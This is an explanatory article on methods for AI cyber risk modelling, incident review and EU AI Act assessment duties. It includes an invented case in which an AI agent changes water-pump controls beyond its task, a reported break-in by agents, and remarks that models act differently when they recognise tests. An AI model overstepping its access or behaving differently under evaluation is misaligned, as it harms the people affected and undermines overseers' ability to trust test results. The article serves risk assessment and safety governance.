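Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per success

Each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given that the attacker has got through the earlier ones. The condition matters because an attacker who has already broken into a network is probably more skilled than average, and so has a better chance at the next stage than a random attacker.

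### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 criminal groups carry out a certain kind of attack, each group tries 20 times a year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success does $1 million of damage. That makes 2,000 attempts, 20 successes and an expected $20 million of damage a year.

Now suppose the groups have a capable AI model. The attacks are easier, so 20 more groups join in, and each group has time for five more attempts. The chance of success rises to 0.0225. The groups also choose slightly richer victims, so the average damage rises to $1.2 million. The groups now make 3,000 attempts a year, with an expected 67.5 successes and $81 million in damage.

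| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 13% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 16% |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 2.25 | 58% |
| Damage per success | $1m | $1.2m | 1.2 | 13% |
| Expected yearly damage | $20m | $81m | 4.05 | 100% |

The last column compares logarithms because the factors multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, that of 4.05 is 1.40, and 0.81 is 58% of 1.40. SaferAI's team used the same approach to find which factors mattered most in their nine scenarios.

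Small gains at separate stages of an attack may combine into a large rise in its overall chance of success. Suppose an attack has four stages, with success chances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.01. If AI raises only the first and last, from 0.2 to 0.3, the overall chance becomes 0.0225. Most attempts still fail at the first stage, but more than twice as many succeed overall. A test of either skill alone would show its success rate rising by half, which might not worry anyone.

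A company can use the same calculation to work out what its safeguards have to achieve. Cancelling the AI's help at one stage cuts the expected damage from $81 million to $54 million. Cancelling it at both cuts the damage to $36 million, which is still well above the original $20 million because there are more attackers, who try more often and do more damage each time. Safeguards would do little good at a stage that attackers already get through 85% of the time, because even perfect help there could raise their overall success by less than a fifth. SaferAI's team therefore didn't ask the experts to estimate AI's effect on such stages.

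### Ranges and simulation

Nobody knows any of these factors exactly, so the modellers ask each expert for a best guess, a lowest plausible value and a highest plausible value. They also ask how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. They then use the answers to fit a curve that shows how likely each value is.

Using only best guesses would often give the wrong answer, because many ranges are lopsided. Suppose an expert thinks a successful attack most likely does $0.6 million of damage, but could do as little as $0.2 million or as much as $3.4 million. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI's modellers use a curve whose average is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest, all divided by six. If the expert's extremes are also the ends of the curve, the average is $1 million, so a modeller who used only the best guess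 would underestimate the yearly damage by 40%.

To combine the ranges, the modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. In each draw, a computer picks one value for each factor from its curve. One draw might have 90 attackers, 30 attempts each, a success rate of 0.02 and $0.8 million per success, which gives $43.2 million. The next might have 110 attackers, 15 attempts each, a success rate of 0.005 and $0.5 million per success, which gives about $4.1 million. After many draws, the modellers can see how the totals are spread and, for example, what share exceed $100 million. They take all the values in a draw from a single expert, because an expert who thinks AI will help attackers a great deal at one stage may think the same of the others, and mixing the experts' answers would hide that.

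The spread of totals shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly damage, but not how much damage might vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues say their method therefore probably underestimates the total risk when a few enormous events account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such events separately. Their simulation also leaves out some connections between factors. For instance, it doesn't account for the fact that more people will probably attempt attacks if attacks become more likely to succeed.

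### What the cyber study found

Nine of the 43 invited experts took part in Murray and colleagues' cyber study, and they covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The scenario had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so a full set of answers was 50 estimates per expert. For comparisons across all nine scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five security specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible figures. The main findings therefore rest on an AI model's estimates of the increase in risk, which were much lower than the human experts' estimates in the one scenario that both covered.

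The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was that of the best systems available in October 2025, which could complete 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. At that level, the estimated yearly damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The second level, a hypothetical system that could complete every task on both benchmarks, gave still higher estimates. Leading models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the second level may now be more relevant.

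Amateur phishing showed the largest rise at the first level. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's help with writing personal messages and gathering information about victims. This sounds plausible, but neither benchmark tests that kind of skill, so the largest rise appears in a scenario that the indicators fit badly.

The estimated damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. One explanation was that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was that the estimates were flawed. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which can lower the average even if no one judged that the damage would be smaller. In the earlier example, keeping the best guess of $0.6 million but narrowing the range to $0.4 million to $0.8 million lowers the average from $1 million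 to $0.6 million. The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI was holding these attackers back.

The rise came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from a better chance of success or greater damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change, and one reason offered was the greater risk of getting caught. The estimates showed many more successful ransomware attacks on small firms as AI improved, but only slightly more on large ones. The results for infrastructure were mixed.

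These estimates all assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, because they have either bypassed its safeguards or are running a modified open model. A company deciding whether to release a model would have to adjust the estimates for its own safeguards. The estimates measure harm only in dollars, so the infrastructure scenarios leave out any deaths. The team presents the results as illustrations and advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The broad pattern, in which AI raises the number and quality of attacks, is more useful than any single multiplier.

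### Covering more ground with rougher numbers

Detailed scenarios can still miss a danger that nobody thought to include. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) puts that problem first. It builds on probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers developed around fault and event trees. Engineers can't split an AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can split a power grid into generators and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing an AI model to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

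In one method, assessors look for hazards by going through the aspects of an AI system one at a time. The aspects fall into four broad groups: what the system can do, what it knows about particular fields, what access and tools it has, and which parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, the assessors imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then look at pairs of aspects, such as strong reasoning and extensive knowledge of computer security. If a model with that pair also has privileged access to a company's network, they treat that as a separate concern.

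For each aspect, the assessors also consider two ways a system can cause harm. It may succeed at something nobody wanted, such as deceiving people, or fail at something people relied on it to do, such as following a safety rule. The framework treats the first kind as the more likely source of very large harms, but accuracy tests mostly detect the second.

Once assessors have identified a hazard, they trace it forwards to its effects and trace possible harms back to their causes, much as in event trees and fault trees. They choose from six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and from wide likelihood bands that can span whole orders of magnitude, rather than giving exact probabilities. To estimate likelihood, they can multiply the chance that the capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows if they do. With invented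 figures of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the result is one in 1,000. The assessors only need to decide whether the likelihood is closer to one in 1,000 than to one in 100 or one in 10,000.

Wisakanto and colleagues say they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors record the results in a report card with totals for different kinds of harm, and log the assumptions behind each estimate. If team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against complacency, but it also means the results are not directly comparable with SaferAI's averages.

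Murray and colleagues call the approach systematic but say that it can produce an overwhelming choice of scenarios. This is a fair criticism, since an assessor with limited time must choose which ones to pursue. But their own selection relies heavily on past attacks, which are a poor guide to harms that no one has seen yet. The two methods would work better together, with a broad search to find scenarios and detailed modelling of the worst ones.

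### Using a network to set thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, ask how to make the companies' thresholds measurable. They object to the way companies treat a threshold as a yes-or-no line between dangerous and safe models. Few companies attach numbers to their thresholds. The AI company Magic wrote of a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's 2023 draft proposed that a model was high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

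Their alternative, the second of the two leading proposals, is a Bayesian network in which the threshold is itself a variable. Its states might be low, medium, high and intolerable, and the network gives a probability for each. Test results, crime statistics and expert opinion inform the other variables. A company could then report, say, a 10% chance that its model had made a risk intolerable, and decide how to respond before the evidence was conclusive.

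They illustrate the idea with phishing. They break AI's contribution into realistic messages, better targeting, automation, and the number of attacks, and look for evidence on each. For targeting, they cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated AI messages, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. For volume, they cite industry counts of about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The experiment is much better evidence about AI, because the fourfold rise also reflects everything else that changed in those five years and started before criminals had chatbots.

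A small example with invented numbers shows how evidence spreads through a network. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that criminals have an AI tool that writes expert-quality messages. If they have one, there is a 60% chance of a surge in successful phishing this year, and if they don't, the chance is 20%. The overall chance of a surge is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 plus 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. If the surge happens, the chance that criminals have the tool rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.32, or about 56%. Analysts can also reason in the other direction, changing the first probability to see how much the threshold variable moves. If one ability moves it much more than any other, analysts should test that ability most often.

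Modellers can add expert opinion to the same calculation by weighting it as though the expert had seen a certain number of cases. In a simple version, an expert's estimate of a 30% success rate, given the weight of ten cases, counts as three successes in ten attempts. If investigators later record 20 successes in 40 real attempts, the combined estimate is 23 out of 50, or 46%. The opinion matters less as cases accumulate.

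Jackson and colleagues recommend networks over Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulations usually need historical data. SaferAI's modellers, however, run their simulations inside a Bayesian network and get many of the ranges from experts, so the two approaches differ more in their output. SaferAI's method estimates the damage per year for each scenario, while Jackson and colleagues want the probability that a threshold has been crossed. They describe where to set that threshold as a question for society, not statistics. Their network would also need constant updating, including changes to its structure as attackers find new methods.

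Members of the SaferAI and Berkeley teams wrote Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper with Wisakanto and others, drawing on a meeting of 22 experts. They see Wisakanto's framework as a base on which either of the other methods can build. They also report no consensus on what counts as the state of the art in AI risk modelling, although the EU's Code of Practice requires providers of the most advanced models to use state-of-the-art methods for it.

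### Biology and loss of control

Modellers have more to work with in cybersecurity than in the other fields they worry about. In biology, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Righetti, is an early attempt to turn test results into an estimate of risk. It combines historical cases, expert opinion and the rates of comparable events. Righetti asks how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised the share of science undergraduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The report gives its answer as a range, alongside its reviewers' median answers. The ten-point rise is hypothetical, but a human uplift trial like the one with 153 novices could supply a measured figure.

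In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) described how SaferAI's method could apply to biological risk. The arithmetic stays the same, but the evidence is very different. A cyber panel can consult decades of records of software flaws and breaches, while a biology panel has to reason about attacks that have never happened. The paper therefore emphasises the choice of panel members. It recommends including people who understand weapons and defence as well as specialists who can interpret the tests, and training them to judge how sure they are. This is a plan for making an estimate, and the result would depend much more on judgement than it does for cyber risk.

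Loss of control fits the formula least well because the first two factors count human attackers and their attempts, and there may be no human attackers. A modeller would have to count something else, such as how many agents are running and how often each has a chance to act against its instructions. Murray and colleagues also note that the scenario has no baseline. People can attack a water company without AI, but loss of control requires an AI system, so there is no existing rate to multiply. Replying to critics of their forum post, SaferAI's modellers agree that loss of control is very different from the nuclear case.

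Touzet and colleagues think no estimate, however good, is enough for the most severe harms. They looked at five fields (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that each combines probabilities with fixed guarantees against events it considers unacceptable. Nuclear engineers can offer such guarantees because they designed the parts and know how they behave, but AI developers train their models on data and can't fully explain how the models work. The researchers therefore call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

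## Reviewing incidents, and how that differs from assessing risk in advance

Capability tests and risk models can assess only the harms that somebody has imagined. Some specialists put more trust in evidence of what goes wrong once people are using a system. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm, takes aviation as its model. Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which the database's editors attribute partly to the industry's constant examination of its own failures.

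An airliner may stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash makes many later flights safer. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so a flaw specific to one model may be gone before anyone finishes investigating it. Lasting lessons are more likely to concern the arrangements around a model, such as who gave it access to what.

### Three definitions of an incident

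What investigators can learn depends on which events they collect, and three public collections draw the line in different places.

The AI Incident Database includes events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The harm need only be alleged because the editors work from public reports and do not rule on whether each claim is true. To decide whether the AI system played a real part, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A near miss, which the guide calls a near harm, counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, the event counts if a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement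 and shuts down, because then a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. This includes harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A company could therefore cause an incident before it releases anything, for instance by infringing copyright when it trains a model. The paper classes near misses as AI hazards, a separate category that covers anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Safety engineers use "hazard" more narrowly to mean a dangerous state of affairs, while the OECD's term also includes events.

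AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident, which covers a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". This includes near misses only if they become public, and it fits slow harms badly, such as a gradual shift in what people believe.

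Suppose an AI agent is about to stop a town's water pumps when an operator disconnects it. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC would both record an incident if public reports described the event. The OECD would record a hazard. If the agent's own safety filter had blocked the command, the AI Incident Database would probably leave the event out, but the OECD's hazard category is wide enough to include it.

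Even with a clear definition, reviewers often can't tell whether harm occurred. In an early analysis of 100 events in the AI Incident Database, analysts recorded harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and marked the other 44 as unclear or unknown. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses in their working definition, but note that the field had reached no consensus by July 2025. The AI Act's reporting duties and the OECD's definition both depend on actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does so for AI. This gap is serious because a near miss can have the same causes as an accident but does far less damage.

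The AI Incident Database also excludes most of what developers learn from testing. Forecasts do not qualify as incidents, and neither do benchmark failures that stay within the test. Researchers have shown that small changes to a stop sign can fool image-recognition software, but the database classifies this as an "issue", meaning a harm that has yet to happen or that nobody has detected. People assessing a risk in advance may therefore share almost no evidence with people reviewing incidents involving the same risk.

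### A review, step by step

In an invented case that shows how a review works, an engineering firm maintains a town's water pumps and uses an AI agent to keep its service records in order. One night the agent changes a setting in the pump controls to match the records, and the pumps stop. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, so it is now plausible that an agent would access systems it shouldn't.

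Before an incident can be reviewed, someone has to notice it. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring that AI providers use. Automatic filters check requests and answers as they pass, slower software rechecks anything suspicious, and other programs search the stored logs from time to time. Staff then separate real incidents from false alarms, which gets harder as alerts multiply. In the town, the control system raises an alarm, but the operators have muted it on the night shift after weeks of false alarms. The water company learns of the failure at six in the morning, when residents ring to complain.

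Investigators then have to secure the evidence before anyone overwrites it. They need the agent's instructions and actions, the model version, and a list of the tools the agent could use. They also need the organisation's records, such as who approved the agent's access and what safeguards were supposed to be in place. No single company is likely to hold all of this. The engineering firm has the instructions, the model's provider may have the outputs, and the water company has the pump data. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not keep enough detail to trace what an agent did. Fuller logs would help investigators but would expose more private information about users.

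The investigators reconstruct the sequence of events from the records. Two weeks before the failure, a manager gave the firm's login access to the pump controls for an urgent repair, and nobody reversed the change. At 2.10 a.m. the agent compared the service records with the controls and found two different pressure limits. At 2.14 it changed the limit in the controls, and the pumps shut down.

Even this simple case is hard to date. The incident may have started at 2.10 or two weeks earlier, and it may have ended when the water came back or when the firm corrected the login. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting form with separate entries for the start, detection and end, in which the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown.

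Once investigators have established the sequence of events, they can look for causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework for agent incidents by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, which draws on research on human error. Investigators using it examine the system itself, including its training, and its working conditions, including its tools and any hostile instructions hidden in material it processed. They also look for reasoning errors, such as misinterpreting a request. In the town, the agent treated an instruction to bring the records into line as permission to change the pumps. The extended login mattered at least as much, because without it the same misreading would have produced only a wrong entry in a spreadsheet.

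A review reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The firm can restrict its login and require a person to approve any change to the pumps, and the water company can fix the false alarms so that operators have no reason to mute them. Official guidance on such follow-up is thin. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items that a report could contain, seven of them mandatory, so that policymakers can learn from harms in other countries, but it gives no specific guidance on what to do after an incident.

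Analysts can then compare the event with others, which requires a common classification scheme. Some schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but its editors have not applied any to every entry. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of the database's incidents in ten categories of harm and to suggest possible causes.

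According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. If the articles about an event disagree, the event gets the most common label. The software writes its summary when it adds the event, usually within days, when investigators may not yet know the cause. The monitor is therefore a better guide to which harms the press is reporting than to why they happen.

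The idea of cataloguing incidents partly comes from computer security. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites the CVE programme, a public list of known software flaws, as one inspiration for the database, which then held more than 750 incidents. A software company can often fix a listed flaw for all its customers with one update. AI incidents can rarely be fixed this way. For example, no update from the model's provider would have corrected the engineering firm's login.

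### The case for starting from incidents

A system in use meets conditions that no test designer would think to set up, such as a muted alarm combined with a forgotten permission. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as developers admit. Harm in real use is direct evidence of how a system behaves there, so investigators don't have to ask whether a laboratory result would carry over.

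Developers who replace this kind of learning with automatic monitoring will miss a good deal. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents in Microsoft's services and found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of gaps in automated coverage.

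Infrastructure was the main cause of the language-model incidents, and engineers have long experience of monitoring it. If people still had to report more than a third of these failures, the share is probably larger for harms that no sensor measures, such as bad medical advice. The figure is less useful as evidence about dangerous behaviour, because many infrastructure failures only slow or interrupt a service, and the AI Incident Database excludes routine downtime. Some people may also have reported problems that a monitor would have caught later.

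Investigators can also find causes that nobody had listed in advance. A capability tester has to choose a skill to test, and a modeller has to choose a scenario, but an investigator can start from the harm and trace its causes as far back as the records allow. If the engineering firm had kept no log of changes to its login, the investigators might have blamed the model for everything.

Incidents also make it harder for a company to control what the public knows. A developer chooses its own tests and decides which results to publish, whereas customers, police and journalists may have evidence about an accident. The AI Incident Database names the alleged developer separately from the organisation that deployed the system, and Atherton and McGregor caution that listing a system does not show that its developer broke the law. Sidhu and colleagues argue that public databases put pressure on providers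 to monitor their systems better. Wei and Heim write that incident reports can help show whether safeguards work and help insurers estimate risks.

Accountability can get in the way of learning from incidents. Staff who expect blame have a reason to describe an event vaguely or not to report it, particularly if it was a near miss that nobody else knows about. Incident counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often people used the same systems safely.

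### Matching past incidents to new products

Incident records can also help people assess a product before release. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a program that takes a description of an AI product and ranks past incidents by relevance to it. The paper draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products.

A language model, GPT-4o, labels each product and incident on eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the way people interact with it. RiskLens then calculates a score:

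Score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜ × text similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share a particular feature and 0 if they don't. Each β is a weight that the program learned in training, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The type of technology has the largest weight of the eight features, 1.178, and the way people interact with the product has the smallest, 0.489. If a pair starts with a score of 0.50, a match on the type of technology raises it to 0.76, and a match on interaction raises it to 0.62.

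RiskLens can match a product with an incident from a different industry. For Fryda, a digital wallet, it selected an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A simpler program that compared only the wording of the descriptions chose a controversy about the images Adobe used to train its image generator. In a test on 50 products, GPT-4o judged the RiskLens match better in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). But GPT-4o had also labelled the features and supplied the relevance ratings on which RiskLens trained, so it was partly evaluating the results of its own labels and ratings. On 50 pairs, the researchers' own choices agreed with GPT-4o's 86% of the time.

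Tang and colleagues then asked 21 people with experience of AI, including graduate students and researchers, to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens, and revise the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, and one described the earlier judgement as "just like a gut feeling". But the study had no control group, and nobody else rated the plans. Some of the improvement may have come from spending up to two hours thinking about the product.

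Participants' main difficulty was deciding whether an old incident applied to a new product. To one participant, the scenario RiskLens had generated seemed disconnected from the privacy incident it was based on. Another pointed out that consent laws differ between countries, and that an incident involving missing consent may not matter to a company that already has consent. Participants also wanted to know what safeguards a product already had and whether a proposed remedy was feasible, and some found the advice too general for their field. They were more convinced that RiskLens had widened the range of risks they considered than that it had improved how they ranked those risks.

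Tang and colleagues responded by adding 13 features, including the country, existing safeguards and the vulnerable groups affected. GPT-4o then preferred RiskLens in 91.4% of comparisons, but the researchers had also changed the judging criteria, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. They argue that even a rejected match can be useful. If someone dismisses an old incident because a safeguard in the new product would have prevented it, they have learned which safeguard to protect.

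A collection of past incidents usually contains the least information about the newest kinds of product. GPT-4o classified 1% of the products that Tang and colleagues collected up to October 2024 as autonomous agents, compared with 18% of the products they added later.

### The two approaches side by side

RiskLens uses records of past failures to assess products that have not yet failed. Most organisations keep incident review separate from advance risk assessment, with different staff and evidence.

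| | Forward-looking assessment | Incident review |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A model and a harm it might cause | An event that caused harm or nearly did |
| Question asked | How likely is this harm, and how bad would it be? | What allowed this to happen, and what would prevent a repeat? |
| Evidence | Test scores, uplift studies, expert estimates, figures on comparable harms | Logs, approval records, witnesses, reports of similar events |
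| Timing | Before release, and again when the model or its use changes | After somebody notices the event, while the records survive |
| Output | An estimate of risk, or a decision to release, restrict or hold back a model | An account of the causes and a list of changes to make |
| Who can do it | Mainly the developer and outsiders to whom it gives access | Whoever holds the records, while outsiders can attempt a rougher version from public reports |
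| Typical error | Missing a route to harm that nobody imagined, or treating a low test score as proof of safety | Fixing the last failure while overlooking harms that have not happened or that nobody reported |

Assessors and reviewers make opposite mistakes about likelihood. An assessor can easily underestimate the likelihood of a harm that requires several failures at once. After an accident, the same combination of failures can look inevitable, and a reviewer may blame an operator for missing a warning that stood out only in hindsight.

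### The same failure from both directions

Suppose that, a year before the pumps stopped, a team had assessed the danger that the same AI model posed to the same water company. The team tested the model and found that it could exploit a flaw in the pump software. With the invented figures from the earlier fault tree and event tree, the yearly chance of a break-in was 20% through the flaw and 10% through a stolen password, or 28% for at least one of them. The alarm and the operator together stopped 81% of intrusions, so the yearly chance that the pumps would stop was 28% × 19%, or about 5%. The team recommended patching the flaw.

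The team was looking for intruders, so it missed the route the agent eventually took with a valid login. It also missed the muted alarm. The assessors assumed that the alarm would reach the operators nine times in ten, but if the operators mute it for eight hours out of 24, it reaches them only six times in ten. If they respond to nine in ten of the alarms that reach them, they would stop 54% of harmful actions rather than 81%.

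Reviewers find both problems after the accident. Suppose they estimate a 30% yearly chance that an agent with a valid login makes a harmful change. The yearly chance that at least one of the three routes works is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7), or about 50%. With the alarm muted at night, 46% of harmful actions get past the operators, so the yearly chance of the pumps stopping is about 23%, more than four times the original estimate.

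| What the companies fix | Chance that a route works | Chance that nobody stops it | Chance that the pumps stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 46% | 23% |
| The software flaw, which the assessors found | 37% | 46% | 17% |
| The login and the alarm, which the reviewers found | 28% | 19% | 5% |
| All three | 10% | 19% | 2% |

The reviewers' fixes do more good in this example, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the flaw had been easy to exploit and the night alarm had worked, the assessors' fix would have done more good. The reviewers might never examine the flaw, since the agent didn't use it, and they would have little reason to check whether the same login opened the chemical dosing controls. An assessor tracing the worst possible harms might well start with those controls, because a wrong dose could poison people, whereas the stopped pumps only left them without water.

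The two kinds of work still share some tools. A fault tree, for example, can guide an investigation as well as a forecast. In the assessors' original tree, if somebody had got in, there was a 71% chance that the software flaw had worked (0.20 ÷ 0.28) and a 36% chance that a stolen password had. These add up to more than 100% because both could have worked. Investigators could use these figures to decide where to look first, but they would need to remember that the real cause might not be in the tree. If it wasn't, the assessors could add it as a new branch once it was found.

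Risk assessment and incident review both depend on a comparison with a world without the AI system. Evaluators make this comparison for possible harms when they measure uplift, and editors at the AI Incident Database make it for harms that have already happened.

Sidhu and colleagues report that Mylius has applied fault trees to AI safety incidents, using language models to infer possible causes from written reports. This is a quick way to produce a first list of causes. But a language model can generate a plausible cause even when the report contains no evidence for it, so investigators would still have to check each branch against the logs.

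## How the law combines assessment before release with incident reporting

In the invented water company case, reviewers found a route to failure that the assessors had missed, but no rule required anyone to tell the assessors. EU lawmakers tried to prevent this by giving both jobs to the model's provider. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider whose model poses systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. It must also "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The provider reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

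A provider uses its assessment to decide whether a model may go on sale, and must reopen the assessment if something later goes wrong. On this view, the provider has to use tests, risk models and accidents as evidence, so lawmakers don't need to settle which is best.

In 2024, while the Code of Practice was in draft, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and several colleagues asked 76 experts to rate 27 ways of reducing systemic risk. The best-rated were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, assessing risks before release, and having outsiders audit models before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed on these measures in each of four areas: critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination. Hardly anyone had yet tried the measures on AI models, so the experts' opinions are weak evidence that they work. But the ratings do show that the experts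 did not see assessment and incident reporting as competing alternatives.

### The assessment before release

The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, and most of the detail is in the Code's safety and security chapter. A provider that has not signed the Code still has the duties in Article 55 but must show in another way that it meets them.

Each signatory starts by writing a framework that describes how it will manage systemic risk (Commitment 1). The framework sets the points during development at which the company will run lighter tests. It also includes the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of giving it final approval.

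For each model, the provider then identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and goes through the steps again.

To identify risks (Commitment 2), the provider lists the harms the model could cause, works out which are systemic, and adds the four that the Code specifies for every model. It then writes risk scenarios for each systemic risk, though the Code sets no minimum number. For the model in the water company's case, a cyber-offence scenario might describe criminals exploiting the flaw in the pump software. A loss-of-control scenario might describe an agent changing the pump settings when nobody asked it to. The assessors in the example missed that second route, and a compulsory loss-of-control scenario would have made it harder to overlook.

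The analysis (Commitment 3) has five elements, which may overlap:

- **Background information.** The provider gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model, for instance from research papers, expert panels, market analyses and past incidents. It uses this evidence to design its tests.
- **Model evaluations.** It tests what the model can do and tends to do, and includes open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.
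- **Risk modelling.** It builds on the scenarios to trace how the risk could turn into harm.
- **Risk estimation.** It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
- **Monitoring after release.** It collects evidence from use, such as user feedback, reports of misuse and the findings of people it pays to look for flaws.

The requirement to estimate risk is looser than risk modellers would like. A provider may give its estimate as a probability distribution, a word such as "moderate", or a position in a grid, such as unlikely but high in impact.

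After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed. Access includes the model's written reasoning, if there is any. The provider cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This is one of the few parts of the procedure in which outsiders produce evidence that the provider does not control.

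### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under Commitment 4, the provider decides whether risk is acceptable using the Code's systemic risk tiers, which resemble the companies' own capability thresholds. The provider defines the tiers by what a model can do, and may add the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. For risks outside the specified four, the provider can use other criteria if tiers don't suit them. It has to explain why its approach keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

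The provider also has to leave a safety margin to allow for failing safeguards, later gains in capability and tests that underestimate the model. Samwald and colleagues give no formula, so this example is invented. A provider decides that the next tier begins when a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 45%. On earlier models, the provider's tests fell short of what users later achieved by as much as 8 percentage points. The provider also expects better tools to add 10 points over the next six months. Adding both to the score gives 63%, so the provider should treat the model as if it had already reached the tier, even though its measured score is 15 points below the threshold.

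A provider may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take the necessary steps, which can include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which commits the company to delay only in narrower circumstances, though the provider still decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

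The provider explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a document called the Model Report (Commitment 7). It must justify its decision in detail and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, attach any available reports from outside evaluators and describe its plans for developing the model over the next six months. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can interpret the scores themselves.

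The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The company must therefore assess its own model before release, and the regulator checks afterwards. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, needs a certificate from the authorities before an airliner can carry passengers.

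### How an incident reopens the assessment

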